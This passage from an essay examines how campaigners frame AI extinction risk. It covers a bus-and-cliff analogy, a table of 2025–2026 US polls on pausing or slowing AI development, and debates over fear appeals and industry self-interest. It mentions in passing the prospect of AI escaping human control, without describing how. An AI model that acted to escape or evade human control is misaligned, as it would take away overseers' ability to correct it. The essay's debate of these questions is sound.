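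The firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole effect. Still, it makes sense that it would help, because it gives people some evidence of a danger, while the bus analogy gives them only an imagined one. The participants were also reacting to proposals for testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", which are much less drastic than a halt. They supported such rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

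### What people tell pollsters

The poll that comes closest to the choice in the bus story is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls seem to show more support for stopping. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that most voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

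The table lists these alongside an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) and two from autumn 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) both describe the AP-NORC poll.

| Source | Published | What American respondents said | Share |
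| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | support independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |
| Labow | October 2026 | government should prioritize keeping AI under human control | 8 in 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | support slow, heavily regulated development | nearly three-quarters |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
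| Common Dreams | September 2026 | support the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | support an immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two-thirds |
| Fortune | October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Mousicos | October 2026 | oppose companies building superintelligent AI | over half |

Much of the apparent disagreement could come from differences in what the polls asked. People can support a pause when it is the only option offered and still prefer slowing down when offered both. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the shares for slow development and for an immediate pause add up to well over 100%, so many people must have supported both. The words "until safety is proven" may also have made the pause sound shorter than it would be. People can also be concerned about a threat to human survival without thinking it likely.

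Agreement also depends on who is asked. In July 2023, pollsters asked 1,001 American voters whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, as did 93% of Soares's audience before he spoke.

Support in a poll doesn't mean people will vote on the issue. When Trippenbach's colleagues surveyed five Western countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. That may have changed since the warnings and accidents of 2026. But the AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI, so Americans who do want action may not know whom to vote for.

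### Does the image assume what it should prove?

A listener who considers whether the driver should brake has already accepted that there is a cliff. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI development has a point of no return, would want to discuss that assumption first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's finding about order suggests that listeners who hear the analogy first may interpret later evidence to fit it.

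Elmore openly acknowledges the assumption, saying that the slogan "Pause AI" also means people are already in too much danger. Ralston responds by shifting the burden of proof. He wants developers to produce clear evidence of safety before they build AI that improves itself. That is a reasonable standard for a product that might kill its users, but it is open to Sunstein's objection to the strongest precautionary principle unless Ralston can show, with more than the cliff analogy, why AI needs an exceptional standard.

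In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) defends the alarm by comparing the track records of the technology critic Ed Zitron and Daniel Kokotajlo. An engineer who checked 26 of Zitron's predictions found that all but one were wrong. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and they do. That record is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo about how fast the bus is going. It is weaker evidence about the cliff, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Bregman's comparison also leaves out people who expect AI to keep improving and still think humans can stay in charge.

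### Fear, and who benefits from it

Frightening people could also backfire. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by asking whether anyone could build safeguards strong enough to keep AI from escaping human control. An executive who admits the danger may hope to reassure people that someone responsible is in charge, but they may instead wonder why he is still developing AI.

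Campaigners partly want to make people more anxious, but this becomes a problem if people stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that to happen, based on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. The theory is weak support for this prediction, since Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its central effects. In Soares's audience, none of the people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimates, and the horrified focus groups became more open to regulation. But these people had all agreed to listen, whereas someone who sees the same message on a phone can scroll past it.

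The last complaint is that warnings about extinction help the companies that issue them. According to *Measuring the Machine*, critics of the 2023 letters pointed out that some of the most prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. One critic, Bryson, called the statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war "openly regulatory interference". An executive can gain from such a warning without changing anything, because it makes the product sound powerful and may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

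This objection has less force against people who want to stop the companies altogether. A ban on superintelligence would take away the product that investors are paying for. Elmore is also not an ally of the industry, and she publicly called Joe Carlsmith a sellout when he announced that he was joining Anthropic. In the July focus groups, conservatives were unmoved by warnings from the people running the companies, which suggests that campaigners also have a practical reason to keep their distance from the industry.
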